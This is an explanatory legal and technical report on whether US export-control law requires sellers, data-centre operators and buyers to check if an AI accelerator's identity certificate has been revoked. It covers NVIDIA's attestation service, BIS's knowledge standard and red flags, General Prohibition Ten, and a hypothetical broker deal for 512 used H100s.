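# Legal duties to check whether an AI chip has been revoked before selling or using it

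## What is a revoked AI chip, and who could be made to check for one?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the very large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the leading designer is the American company NVIDIA. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most capable chips, chiefly to keep them out of China, but smugglers have moved many there anyway. Each modern accelerator has a unique identity. The issuer of that identity or a government could revoke a particular chip by announcing that nobody should trust or accept it any longer, for instance because it disappeared on its way to a licensed customer. Revocation does not by itself stop the chip from working, so its effect on a smuggler depends on whether the next seller, cloud operator or buyer checks whether the chip has been revoked, and on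 what happens to those who sell or use it despite finding that it has.

No enacted law appears to require anyone to check whether an AI chip has been revoked. The closest body of law is US export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers the controls on chips under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes those regulations and their penalties.

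These rules also apply outside the United States. Suppose BIS licenses a shipment of servers from California to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. That shipment is an export. If the Malaysian firm then sends the servers to Shenzhen, that is a reexport. If it sells them to another company in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer, and the EAR can require permission for this too. Diversion means moving a chip to any place, user or use that its export authorisation does not allow.

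### Serial numbers, keys and certificates

The simplest way to identify a chip is by its serial number, which the maker prints on a label and keeps in its records. But labels are easy to fake. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 US indictment of three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro. According to the charges, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. The paper suggests screening chips by serial number first, then confirming their identity with a cryptographic test while they are powered on.

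That test relies on a pair of keys. The chip signs messages with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains in a security analysis that NVIDIA's H100 has a device identity key fused into its hardware and a device identity certificate for that key. That certificate is part of a chain of five. The chain starts with NVIDIA's root certificate, which the checker trusts from the start, followed by certificates for the model, the provisioning authority and the individual device. The last certificate covers an attestation key, which the chip derives by combining its fused secret with measurements of its own firmware.

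An issuer can publish revocations as a list or answer queries about individual certificates. With a certificate revocation list, the issuer publishes the serial numbers of all the certificates it has withdrawn, and everyone who relies on them downloads the list from time to time. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on connected household and industrial devices, describes a network design that uses such a list. The login server fetched each new list and verified its integrity, but the software read the list into memory only at start-up. Until somebody restarted it, the server kept admitting devices whose certificates had been revoked. A chip dealer could similarly rely on a genuine copy of a list that is a day or a week out of date.

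The alternative is an online service that gives the status of a single certificate on request. The usual standard is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), and NVIDIA runs an OCSP service for its GPUs.

### One status check, step by step

A check on an H100 starts in a verifier, a program that runs inside a protected virtual machine on the same server.

1. The verifier reads the chip's identity. It takes the device identity and attestation certificates from the GPU and the other three from the driver software. It then substitutes its own copy of the root certificate, since a tampered driver could supply a false one.
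2. It verifies the signatures up the chain and asks NVIDIA's service about the status of each certificate.
3. The service returns a signed and dated answer: "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The worked example in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* shows a "good" answer from 11 September 2024 at 05:56:09 GMT, with the next update due exactly one day later.
4. The chip proves that it holds the key. The verifier supplies a nonce, a number for use only once, and the GPU signs a report that contains this number along with measurements of its firmware and settings. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values from NVIDIA.

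The fourth step ties the lookup to a physical chip. Without it, a seller could present the certificate of an unrevoked chip while supplying a different one. The verifier can also put a nonce in the status query, and a matching nonce in the reply shows that it isn't an old reply being reused. NVIDIA's sample command omits this nonce. A reply without one could be reused until its day of validity ended, even if the issuer revoked the chip an hour after signing the reply.

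A "good" answer means only that the issuer has not withdrawn the certificate. It does not show where the chip is, who owns it or whether it left the United States lawfully. The full set of results in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes the certificate's status, the reason for any revocation, the hardware model, a device identifier and the firmware and driver versions, but has no field for location, owner or export licence. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) note in *5G CATS* that identity schemes in general tell chips apart without locating them. Finding a chip takes a separate technique, location verification, which relies on inspections or on timing the chip's replies to trusted servers.

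### What NVIDIA's service covers today

The service has been generally available since July 2023, when it covered the H100's device certificates and the certificates for its drivers and firmware. NVIDIA added NVSwitch, the chip that links GPUs together, in August 2024, according to its *Releases* page. NVIDIA presents the whole system as a way to prove that hardware is genuine and unmodified, and does not list export enforcement among its purposes. The system's main use is confidential computing, which shields a customer's data and code from the machine's operator while they are being processed.

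The same service could technically mark smuggled chips, since a revocation already carries a reason. But the documentation for the attestation services does not list diversion as a ground for revocation, and there is no known case of NVIDIA revoking a chip's certificate because the chip was smuggled. NVIDIA gives the conventional reasons for revoking a certificate in a manual for its network switches, such as a leaked private key or a compromise of the issuing authority. It also maintains certificate policies for its device identity system, which may allow wider grounds. On the available evidence, the service marks compromised keys and withdrawn firmware, and a "good" result does not show that a chip was exported legally.

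The word "revoked" also covers more than one situation in this system. If any certificate in the GPU's chain has been revoked, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using "the current device or software" and obtain a replacement. If the revoked certificate belongs to a driver or firmware version, the user can install another version, and the chip itself is fine. A certificate can also be placed on hold, which is normally a suspension that the issuer can lift, and NVIDIA's tools raise a warning when this happens. A law that banned dealing in "revoked" chips without distinguishing these cases would apply to machines that only need a software update as well as to stolen ones.

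The guide's advice also leaves the decision with the user, so a revoked chip can stay in service. Rajaraman and colleagues propose a chip that would instead stop computing when a short-lived permit lapses and resume when it passes its next location test. They have tested parts of the design, but only in simulation.

Access to the service is also limited. NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 anyone querying it would need an account and an access key. Its terms allow users without an enterprise licence to use the services only to develop a confidential computing product, which suits a software team better than a dealer in used servers. Independent verifiers still depend on NVIDIA. Intel's verification service, for example, can examine GPU evidence locally but gets the certificate status from NVIDIA. Sites with no internet connection can use an on-premises product that stores status data,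 but only under an agreement with NVIDIA, according to its *Customer-Managed Attestation* page. If a legislature made checking compulsory under these arrangements, NVIDIA would decide who could comply and on what terms.

### Is there a register of diverted chips?

There appears to be no public register of diverted chips that a buyer could search by serial number, as there is for stolen cars in some police databases. Current proposals also suggest this, since they ask governments to build a more basic record of who owns which chip. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to create a central registry of serial numbers and owners. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) outlines a version in which owners register each chip and its location with a regulator and update the entry at every sale, and rates it feasible in under a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*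 (2026) puts a registry that follows chips from fabrication to destruction in its near-term category, partly because so few factories can make them.

BIS has some of the relevant records. Licence applications and export filings record quantities and end users, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these total past shipments and do not show what is at a site now. The government keeps the export filings confidential. So to revoke the chips in a diverted shipment, an authority would first have to identify the individual chips from the shipment record, presumably with help from the designer or the server maker.

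It would also have to learn of the diversion, and diversions tend to be discovered late. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore under false end-user paperwork. Rajaraman and colleagues note that investigators in this and similar cases reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. A chip could be resold several times in that period, and each buyer's check would correctly return "good".

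### The hands a chip passes through

NVIDIA designs the H100 and issues its certificate, so it is the one party that could both revoke the chip and answer questions about it. NVIDIA sells some chips directly to large customers. Others go to server makers such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, which have to power up the chip to test a finished machine and could run the full check then. Many servers then go to a distributor. Avellar and Grunewald name three major ones, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, which rarely sell to end customers and instead supply smaller resellers scattered around the world.

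A distributor with sealed boxes could compare serial numbers with a list of revoked chips, if one existed, but a chip cannot sign a proof of its identity until someone unpacks and connects it. The buyer can run this identity check during installation, but has usually paid by then. A cloud operator, which rents out computing power by the hour, is in the best position in the supply chain to check, because its chips are running and online, and it could repeat the check every day. The operator's customer, the tenant, never handles the hardware and sees only what the operator exposes. Some rented GPUs do not give tenants access to the manufacturer's attestation. For those, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes a weaker substitute that combines a physical fingerprint of the chip with an estimate of its distance from known servers.

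The chip may then re-enter the supply chain when a data centre sells old equipment through a reseller. A status check would probably be most useful at this point, because the buyer cannot see a used chip's history, whereas a new chip has had little opportunity to be lost or diverted.

Avellar and Grunewald explain that NVIDIA and the server makers are not responsible for what distributors and resellers do later unless these companies had "knowledge" of a plan to divert the chips, a legal term that covers more than certainty. A foreign reseller is liable in its own right, because under the EAR "the law follows the goods". In *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen want one body to be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however often it is resold. They suggest BIS, the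 chip designers or a trusted third party.

The industry now focuses on vetting customers. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), the NVIDIA chief executive's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, describes a global team that evaluates potential sales, conducts due diligence and looks for red flags (suspicious circumstances in a deal). Huang also conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Vetting a customer is different from checking a chip, because a respectable buyer can be offered a smuggled chip and a front company can buy a chip with a clean record.

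### Four separate duties

A statute could impose any of four duties without the others. A duty to check would require a party to look up a chip's status before selling it, installing it or renting it out. A duty to refrain would forbid going ahead if the answer was "revoked". A duty to report would require whoever found the revoked chip to tell BIS or the issuer. Without that duty, a seller could decline the deal and the chip could still end up with a less careful buyer. A duty to keep records would require the party to save the signed answer, so an investigator could later see what the party knew on the day of the sale.

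A duty not to sell or use revoked chips rewards dealers who never check, unless the law also requires checks or treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. If the law requires only a check, someone who finds that a chip has been revoked can still sell or use it. The right mix of duties also differs from party to party. For example, a tenant could reasonably be required to report a revoked chip, but could hardly be required to keep an inventory of someone else's data centre.

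Existing US law contains parts of a duty to check. The EAR forbid dealing in an item while knowing that an export violation has occurred, which is a duty to refrain. They also require an exporter to inquire when red flags appear, which is the closest thing to a duty to check. Companies must keep export records, though Avellar and Grunewald observe that the general rule does not extend to inventory logs. Data centres that BIS has approved in advance under its "validated end user" programme do have to keep such logs and report twice a year. None of these rules mentions a chip's revocation status.

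Avellar and Grunewald's survey supports the view that there is no legal requirement to check whether a chip has been revoked. It lists ten ways of verifying compliance, from site visits to surprise requests to send a chip back, and a revocation lookup is not one of them. Some doubt remains because BIS can make verification a condition of an individual export, and such a condition could require one company to check a chip's status even without a general rule.

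## Does export law already oblige a seller or buyer to look into a chip's history?

Export law generally does not require this. A seller with no reason for suspicion may rely on what a customer says, and no rule requires the buyer of a used chip to trace it back to its first export. The duty to inquire begins only when there is a red flag, and the consequences of ignoring one depend largely on how the law defines knowledge.

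### What counts as knowledge

Section 772.1 of the EAR defines knowledge to include both "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur" and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Evidence of a person's "conscious disregard" of facts they knew, or of their "willful avoidance of facts", can establish that awareness. Variants such as "reason to know" and "reason to believe" have the same meaning. BIS (2024) reproduces the definition in its guidance of 10 July 2024.

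Suppose a dealer buys used H100s that somebody smuggled into Shenzhen and later out again. If the seller told the dealer this, the dealer has positive knowledge. If the seller said nothing, but the crates carry Shenzhen freight labels that nobody can explain, the dealer may be aware of a high probability that the chips were smuggled. A dealer who reads the labels and puts the chips on sale anyway has consciously disregarded a known fact. A dealer who asks the seller to repack everything before delivery, to avoid seeing labels that might raise questions, is wilfully avoiding facts.

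Conscious disregard and wilful avoidance are therefore evidence of awareness, not separate kinds of knowledge. On this reading, an agency that proves a dealer avoided learning some fact still has to show that the dealer suspected something, so carelessness alone should not be enough.

In 2004 BIS proposed to add a "reasonable person" standard to the definition of "knowledge" and to replace the words "high probability". Under that standard, a dealer might have been treated as knowing whatever a sensible dealer would have found out, perhaps including the result of a routine lookup. The current text contains neither change. Its "high probability" test dates from 1996, according to a post on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog, and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act has used the same test since 1988 for bribes that companies pay through agents.

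It is harder to say what a company knows, because different employees know different things. Export Law Blog, discussing BIS's charges against Amplifier Research, objected that the definition of knowledge does not settle when a company knows something. BIS's guidance partly answers this by saying that an employee's knowledge can count as the firm's. If a data-centre technician sees a "revoked" result and tells nobody, the firm may still have known.

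### When a seller has to ask questions

The main guidance on using this definition is BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, known as the "Know Your Customer" guidance. A company first considers whether anything about a deal is abnormal. BIS's examples include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a customer offering cash for a very expensive item that buyers would normally finance, and a freight forwarder as the final destination. If the company finds such a red flag, it must ask about the end use, end user and destination, and then reconsider all the information it has. It may proceed if the answers explain the red flag. If they don't, it should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS, for instance in a licence application, and wait.

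Without a red flag, exporters have "no affirmative duty" to "inquire, verify, or otherwise 'go behind'" what a customer has told them. This is the best textual evidence that the EAR contain no general duty to look up a chip, since a lookup is a way to verify claims about it. The passage is about customers, and a buyer of used chips relies on a supplier's claims instead, but nothing in the supplement suggests that BIS expects companies to investigate suppliers more deeply than customers.

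BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind", for example by instructing sales staff to tell customers not to discuss where a product is going. A policy of avoiding bad news would not protect the firm, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor. The warning mainly concerns firms that cut off "information that comes to your firm in the normal course of business". An entry in a register that the firm has never checked does not obviously fit that description.

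BIS describes a "duty to check out" red flags, but also states that the guidance does not change or interpret the EAR. So a seller who skips the inquiry has probably not committed a violation by that alone. But if the chips turn out to have an illegal past or an illegal destination, the sale itself may be a violation, and the unexplained red flag is evidence that the seller had knowledge.

Companies need not investigate without a red flag unless there is "an express requirement in the EAR", and BIS has written such requirements for other checks. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added procedures for the factories that make and package chips. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on chip exports to China requires the recipient to screen its remote users, and sets a condition that every shipment must meet before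 it leaves the United States. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, calls for "robust due diligence" on customers. None of these rules is known to require a revocation lookup. It is harder to argue that the law already implies one when BIS has spelled out other checks in such detail.

### Red flags about the item itself

In January 2026 the supplement listed 29 red flags. Most concern the customer, the route or the intended use. Red flags 22 and 23 come closest to addressing a chip's history.

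Red flag 22 applies when a company receives an order or request related to an item that needs an export licence, and "there is uncertainty about the license history for the item". BIS gives the example of a company with information that nobody obtained the required licence, or that BIS would probably have refused one. The company has to resolve the doubt before it does anything further with the item, including installing, servicing or upgrading it. If a firm in China asks an engineering company to install eight-GPU servers of a type that BIS normally refuses to license for China, the engineering company has to find out how the servers got there, even if it had no part in the original sale. Red flag 23 is narrower and covers requests to work on an item that a third party altered after export for a more advanced use.

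Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* identifies eight new red flags in the December 2024 rule, and red flag 22 appears to be one of them. Red flag 22 already creates a duty to look into an item's past, but only when there is some doubt about that past.

It is unclear how much doubt is needed to raise the red flag. On a broad reading, a missing licence record is enough to count as "uncertainty", so nearly every used accelerator in a country to which exports need a licence raises the flag. On a narrow reading, the company must have some information that points to a missing licence, as in BIS's example. The narrow reading fits better with the general rule that companies need not verify what looks normal, but the broad one fits the wording of the red flag better, because BIS introduces the missing licence with "for example". A cautious dealer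 would follow the broad reading.

Red flag 22 is also addressed only to exporters, reexporters and those who transfer items within a foreign country. A company in Ohio that buys used chips from a neighbour and runs them in Ohio is none of these. It could still break General Prohibition Ten, but only if it dealt in or used the chips with knowledge of an export violation.

Parts of the list have changed or are on hold. Red flag 28, on cloud services for AI training, depends on an export classification for AI model weights. The November rule removed that classification, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so red flag 28 has presumably been removed or no longer has any effect. Red flag 29 imposes an "affirmative duty" to work out how much of a foreign company belongs to blacklisted owners, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension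 of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends it until 10 January 2027. The November rule also amends Part 732, but BIS's summary mentions diligence on customers and not the history of individual chips.

### The 2025 guidance on diverted chips

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published on 13 May 2025, lists eleven red flags specifically for advanced chips, none of which concerns the chip itself.

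| Subject | Number | Red flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The customer's buying record | 2 | No advanced chips before October 2022; a sharp increase after that date |
| Identity and addresses | 5 | A home address for a large order; little online presence, or a website that differs between languages; an end user based at a law office, virtual office or shipping company; an address shared with or similar to that of a blacklisted party; recipients whose business has no use for so many chips |
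| Destination and headquarters | 2 | An unknown delivery address or headquarters; a purchaser in a country that needs a licence |
| The data centre and its users | 2 | No confirmation of enough power, cooling or space; no confirmation that a cloud provider's users are headquartered outside China |
| The chip's serial number, past owners or licence history | 0 | None |

The only history covered in the list of red flags is the customer's buying record. This is a crude test, because any AI cloud company founded since October 2022 raises the first red flag just by being new.

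BIS also recommends seven due-diligence actions for new customers and cloud providers. A seller should look at:

- when the customer was incorporated;
- who owns it;
- whether its business fits the order;
- whether the data centre can run more than 10 megawatts of such servers, which calls for extra scrutiny.

For the other three actions, the seller should warn customers that the chips are subject to the EAR, obtain a certificate naming the end user and end use, and get a written statement from the data centre that the user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. BIS suggests site visits or independent auditors to confirm these statements.

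The guidance ends with a list of information worth collecting, including installation addresses, the name of the next customer if the chips are for resale, and a list of the items with their export classification numbers. The item list is the closest BIS comes to identifying individual chips, but every H100 has the same classification number, so the number can't distinguish a smuggled chip from a legal one. Adding a column for serial numbers would be a small change that would make it possible to check an order against a register.

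BIS does not appear to have revised the eleven red flags in 2026, but it has issued other guidance. Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the Commerce Department would enforce licence requirements for companies headquartered in China even when they operate elsewhere. Further guidance followed on 17 June, according to a letter to BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, on the Senate Banking Committee's website. The letter criticises the agency for leaving open a loophole in the rule for chip factories. Companies may also have fewer chances to ask BIS what it expects. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes the Commerce Department as emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry.

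### What a letter from BIS does to a company's knowledge

BIS can also tell a company directly about a problem, using several kinds of notice that differ in legal effect. It explained these notices in July 2024, when the main concern was diversion to Russia.

A supplier-list letter names foreign parties that have sent goods to places or users of concern. WilmerHale's *BIS Sets Higher KYC Standards for Companies and Universities* (2024) describes a round of letters that each named more than 600 such parties. According to BIS, the recipient must check any deal with a named party for red flags, so the name alone is apparently not a red flag. But BIS is not entirely consistent, because it also expects a company with a list of likely violators to find "affirmative information" that a listed party has stopped any violations before the company exports to it, and to keep detailed records of how it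 reached that conclusion.

BIS uses a red-flag letter to tell a company that an existing customer may have illegally passed on the same type of item the company previously sold it. It uses a Project Guardian request to ask a company to watch for a specific party or for inquiries about a specific item, suspend any matching order and contact the local enforcement office. BIS treats both as notice of a high probability that a violation may occur. Because the definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, a recipient can hardly claim ignorance afterwards. If it goes ahead without resolving the red flag, BIS will treat the warning as an aggravating factor.

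An "is informed" letter imposes a licence requirement on its recipient for particular items, destinations or activities. The recipient violates the EAR if it carries out a covered transaction without the licence, regardless of how suspicious the deal looked. The public Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies and organisations, works in a similar way but applies to everyone who takes part in a transaction subject to the EAR. The licence requirement applies even to those who haven't read the list, so in practice exporters have to screen their customers' names.

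The other letters affect only those who receive them. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024) reported that BIS had not published its own list of nearly 700 suppliers. A dealer who never received the list could trade in good faith with a supplier on it. That dealer could consult a public register of revoked chips, but would learn of a revocation only by searching the register.

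### Would a published revocation be a red flag?

No known BIS guidance discusses revoked chips. By inference from the existing rules, though, a published revocation would probably be a red flag for anyone who saw it, at least if the stated reason was diversion. BIS's lists of red flags are not exhaustive, and red flag 22 already covers information that nobody obtained a required licence. A notice that a particular chip disappeared on its way to a licensed customer is information of this kind. A dealer who saw the notice would have to ask for an explanation and, without a convincing one, either refrain from the transaction or go to BIS.

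In May 2025 BIS also set a partial precedent by publishing guidance on Chinese-designed AI chips, including certain Huawei Ascend chips, that were likely developed or made in violation of the EAR. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, this notice "confers BIS's own knowledge onto industry". If BIS can put industry on notice about a product line, it could presumably do the same for a list of serial numbers.

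But this inference does not extend to revoked chips. A dealer can recognize an Ascend chip by its name and so connect it with the warning, whereas a revoked H100 looks like any other H100. Even a dealer who has heard that BIS publishes a list of revoked chips has to look up a particular chip's number to learn whether it is on the list, and the existing rules require an inquiry only after something has already looked suspicious.

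How strong a red flag a revocation is would also depend on who revoked the chip and why. A revocation by BIS for diversion would be close to a red-flag letter, and might well amount to notice of a high probability of diversion. A revocation by NVIDIA on the same ground would be serious evidence, but a dealer could reasonably ask what it was based on. A revocation over a leaked key would not be a red flag about exports. A revocation with no stated reason is harder to judge. A sensible dealer would ask the issuer for the reason, and one who preferred not to ask would be getting close to wilful avoidance.

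### Is ignoring a free register wilful avoidance?

There is a serious argument that existing law would in effect make the check compulsory once a good register existed. If the register were free, took seconds to search and was known to everyone in the trade, a dealer who never used it would most likely be trying not to find out. The definition of knowledge includes wilful avoidance, and BIS tells companies not to put on "blinders that prevent the learning of relevant information". BIS also seems increasingly willing to rely on probability. In *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, Hughes Hubbard interprets the May 2025 guidance as preparation for more cases based on high probability.

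However, BIS's treatment of a similar register suggests that failing to check one is not in itself wilful avoidance. The Trade Integrity Project, run by a British organisation called the Open-Source Centre, has a free website where anyone can search or download a list of companies that have shipped sensitive goods to Russia since 2023. In July 2024, BIS said it "strongly encourages" exporters of those goods to screen their customers against the list, and called this a "best practice". In guidance for banks, BIS likewise recommends reviewing customers against such lists as a best practice. If ignoring a free public list were already wilful avoidance, the check would not be optional, and BIS would have had good reason to say so.

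This evidence isn't conclusive. An agency can call something a best practice one year and cite a company's failure to do it as evidence the next. BIS has also taken a broad view of knowledge in at least one case. GW Thompson Law questions a charging letter in which BIS relied on a tip-off from an outside source without addressing whether the exporter had read it. If an unread tip-off can establish knowledge, perhaps an unread register can too. The case is weaker for a register, because a tip-off is sent to a particular company about a particular matter, while a register entry is addressed to nobody. The lawyer's question shows that the argument is open to dispute even for a tip-off.

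Failing to consult a register is probably not wilful avoidance on its own, but other facts could make it strong evidence of wilful avoidance. For example, a dealer might search the register for chips from established sellers but skip the search for a supplier whose prices are suspiciously low. A manager might tell staff to stop searching after several lots came back revoked. Either pattern would suggest that the company suspected it would find revoked chips.

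Automatic checks are another such case. A data centre operator who runs NVIDIA's verifier receives the revocation status in the normal course of business. An operator who switched off that step to avoid seeing revocations would come very close to what BIS means by self-blinding. An operator who had never installed the verifier would be in a much better legal position, even though both would know equally little about their chips.

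### A broker and 512 used accelerators

Suppose a reseller in Dubai offers a broker in Rotterdam 512 used H100s in 64 eight-chip servers. The price is normal and the reseller has traded honestly before, but it has no invoices, no export licence and no name for the first owner. Exports of these chips to the United Arab Emirates need an American licence. Assume that the broker's onward shipment to a Dutch data centre does not need one, so the outcome depends on what the broker knows about the chips' history.

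**With no register**, the chips still needed a licence to be in Dubai, and nobody can produce one. On the broad reading of red flag 22, that is enough to require an inquiry. The broker could ask the reseller where the servers came from, ask the server maker who first bought the servers with those serial numbers, and ask that buyer for the licence. If the answers are consistent, the sale can go ahead. If the reseller refuses to help and the server maker won't disclose its customers, the broker should decline the sale or consult BIS. On the narrow reading, the broker could argue that no inquiry was required, because missing papers are common in the used market and no fact pointed to smuggling.

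General statistics would not settle that argument. Suppose, for illustration, that one used chip in a hundred had been diverted. If the 512 chips came from separate sources, the chance that at least one was diverted would be 1 − 0.99^512, or about 99.4 per cent. But 64 matching servers probably came from one or two data centres, and smugglers tend to move whole shipments. In that case the chance that the lot contains diverted chips may be close to one in a hundred, which is not a high probability. The broker's knowledge therefore has to come from facts about this lot, such as the missing papers and the reseller's answers.

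**If a register exists but the broker ignores it**, the missing papers matter more. They are already a red flag, at least on the broad reading, so the broker can no longer just take the reseller's word. Searching the register for 512 serial numbers is free, and a broker who skipped it would struggle to show that the inquiry was genuine. If the register listed the chips as diverted at the time, BIS would have a good argument for wilful avoidance. If the issuer revoked them only six months later, a search would have found nothing, and skipping it would prove much less.

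If the reseller instead supplies a full set of plausible papers, including the licence and the first owner's invoice, there is probably no red flag. The broker can then most likely ignore the register without breaking any current rule, even if all 512 chips are in it.

If a register returns "revoked: diverted", the broker can no longer rely on a lack of suspicion. The result makes the broker aware of a high probability that the chips were diverted, and perhaps gives positive knowledge if BIS itself made the entry after an investigation. To explain the entry adequately, the broker would need evidence that addresses it directly, such as confirmation from the issuer that it had mistyped the serial numbers, or proof that BIS had since authorised the chips' release. The other party's apparent honesty or record of good dealing would not be enough. The broker should also save the result and the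 correspondence, as BIS advises companies to do when they resolve a red flag.

A mixed result is perhaps more likely. If the register lists only 16 of the 512 chips, the broker can't simply remove the two servers that hold them and buy the other 62. The 16 revocations are a red flag for the whole lot, because all the servers came from the same reseller with the same papers missing, and the authorities may not yet have traced the rest of the shipment.

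Even 512 results of "good" would not fully clear the sale. They would be useful evidence of good faith, but the chips would still be in Dubai and no one could produce a licence for them, so the broker would still have to ask how they got there.

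## Who is liable when a diverted or revoked chip is knowingly sold or used?

Anyone who buys, sells, runs, stores, finances or repairs a chip while knowing that it was exported illegally can be liable under US export law. This applies regardless of who made the illegal shipment, how many owners the chip has had since, or whether anyone has revoked it. A revocation matters mainly because a person who sees it may learn that the chip was exported illegally. An entry in a register could therefore lead to prison for a dealer who saw it but have no legal consequence for one who never looked.

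### The ban on dealing in an illegally exported chip

The main rule is General Prohibition Ten in BIS's *Part 736*. To show a breach, BIS has to prove that a person did one of the forbidden acts to an item subject to the EAR, that there was an export violation connected with the item, and that the person knew of the violation. The violation may have already happened, be about to happen, or only be intended.

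The forbidden acts cover almost everything one can do with a chip, including buying, ordering, selling, lending, financing, storing, moving, hiding and disposing of it. They also include using and servicing it, so a data centre that bought smuggled chips in good faith and later learned they were smuggled could break the rule just by leaving them switched on.

BIS has applied General Prohibition Ten to the use of controlled items. In 2022 it accused Aeroflot, Utair and Azur Air of operating controlled aircraft without permission. According to BIS's account in World Airline News, even the airlines' domestic flights violated the prohibition if the aircraft had entered Russia without the required licence after 2 March.

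Section 764.2(e), in BIS's *Part 764*, repeats General Prohibition Ten in slightly different words and also covers negotiations. A broker who negotiates a deal for smuggled chips may therefore have broken it even if a rival wins the deal. Both provisions rest on a similar ban in ECRA, which in the U.S. Code ends with the words "unless valid authorization is obtained therefor". That phrase lets BIS give individual holders permission to carry on. The EAR's standing licence exceptions do not apply to General Prohibition Ten, so a holder cannot decide for itself that it qualifies for one.

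BIS has for many years charged people with acting with knowledge of a violation. In one case in vLex's *Final Decisions and Orders*, BIS alleged that a respondent named Montgomery negotiated, bought, sold or financed goods for Macedonia in 2003 while knowing of violations of a denial order, which bans someone from taking part in US exports. BIS can also choose this charge when a simpler one seems available. GW Thompson Law describes a settlement with Unisol, a company that sold thermal cameras for export to Ecuador, Mexico and Venezuela without the required licences. BIS charged Unisol with acting with knowledge of a violation instead of with exporting without a licence.

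### When a revocation proves nothing about exports

Under General Prohibition Ten, nobody may rely on a licence after receiving notice that BIS has revoked it, but the rule gives no legal status to the revocation of a chip. In a case about a revoked chip, BIS would still have to prove an export violation, and the register entry would only be evidence of one.

General Prohibition Ten does not apply to the sale of a chip unless someone exported the chip illegally or means to. If NVIDIA revoked an H100's certificate because someone had extracted the chip's private key, a dealer in Ohio who knew of the revocation could sell the chip to a neighbour without committing an export violation. If the dealer hid the revocation, the buyer might have a claim for misrepresentation under contract or fraud law. Selling a chip in Dallas that thieves took from a Texas warehouse may well be a crime, but it would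 not violate General Prohibition Ten without an illegal export or a plan for one.

If BIS mistakenly lists a chip as diverted when it never left its licensed site, the main charge against a buyer should fail because there was no violation to know about. BIS could still argue that a buyer who thought the chip was smuggled had attempted a violation, which section 764.2(c) separately forbids. It is unclear whether BIS would bring such a case.

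The rule can also apply to chips with only a trivial violation in their history. An exporter might send a server to the right customer under a valid licence but make a mistake in the electronic export filing. That mistake is a violation connected with the server, so the rule, read literally, would forbid anyone who knew of it to use the server. BIS avoids this result by asking only for a notification and a corrected filing when the filing error is the sole violation. A register that marked chips "export violation" without giving details would not distinguish this server from a smuggled one.

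### A list of aircraft and a list of chips

BIS has at least twice used General Prohibition Ten to warn people worldwide about particular goods. The earlier warning is more like a revocation list. *Commerce Identifies Aircraft Exported to Russia In Apparent Violation* (2022), which BIS published on 18 March, listed commercial and private aircraft that had flown into Russia, apparently without the licences they needed. BIS warned that "providing any form of service to these aircraft requires authorization", including refuelling and spare parts. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, the list gave the type, tail number and serial number of nearly 100 aircraft.

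Twelve days later, BIS's *Commerce Department Updates List Of Aircraft Exported To Russia In Apparent Violation* (2022) added 73 aircraft to the list, removed 12, and gave new tail numbers for aircraft that had apparently been re-registered in Russia. A list of revoked chips would need the same upkeep, because smugglers can relabel servers, which is easier than repainting a jet.

Peter Lichtenbaum, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, writes in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) that General Prohibition Ten had mostly come up when companies disclosed their own violations and needed permission to keep dealing with the goods. With the aircraft list, BIS took the new step of using the rule in advance, to give a whole industry knowledge of a probable violation and so deter it from dealing with the planes. In Lichtenbaum's view, any company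 that serviced a listed aircraft met the knowledge requirement.

Publishing a list may not give everyone knowledge of what is on it. The EAR define knowledge as awareness, and a mechanic who has never heard of BIS's aircraft list does not become aware of its contents when BIS publishes it. Federal law does treat publication in the Federal Register as notice to the people affected, whether or not they read it, but BIS issued the aircraft list as a press release. Publishing a list of revoked chips in the Federal Register would strengthen BIS's case against dealers who never consulted it, though a court might still distinguish between notice of the list and knowledge that a particular chip is on it.

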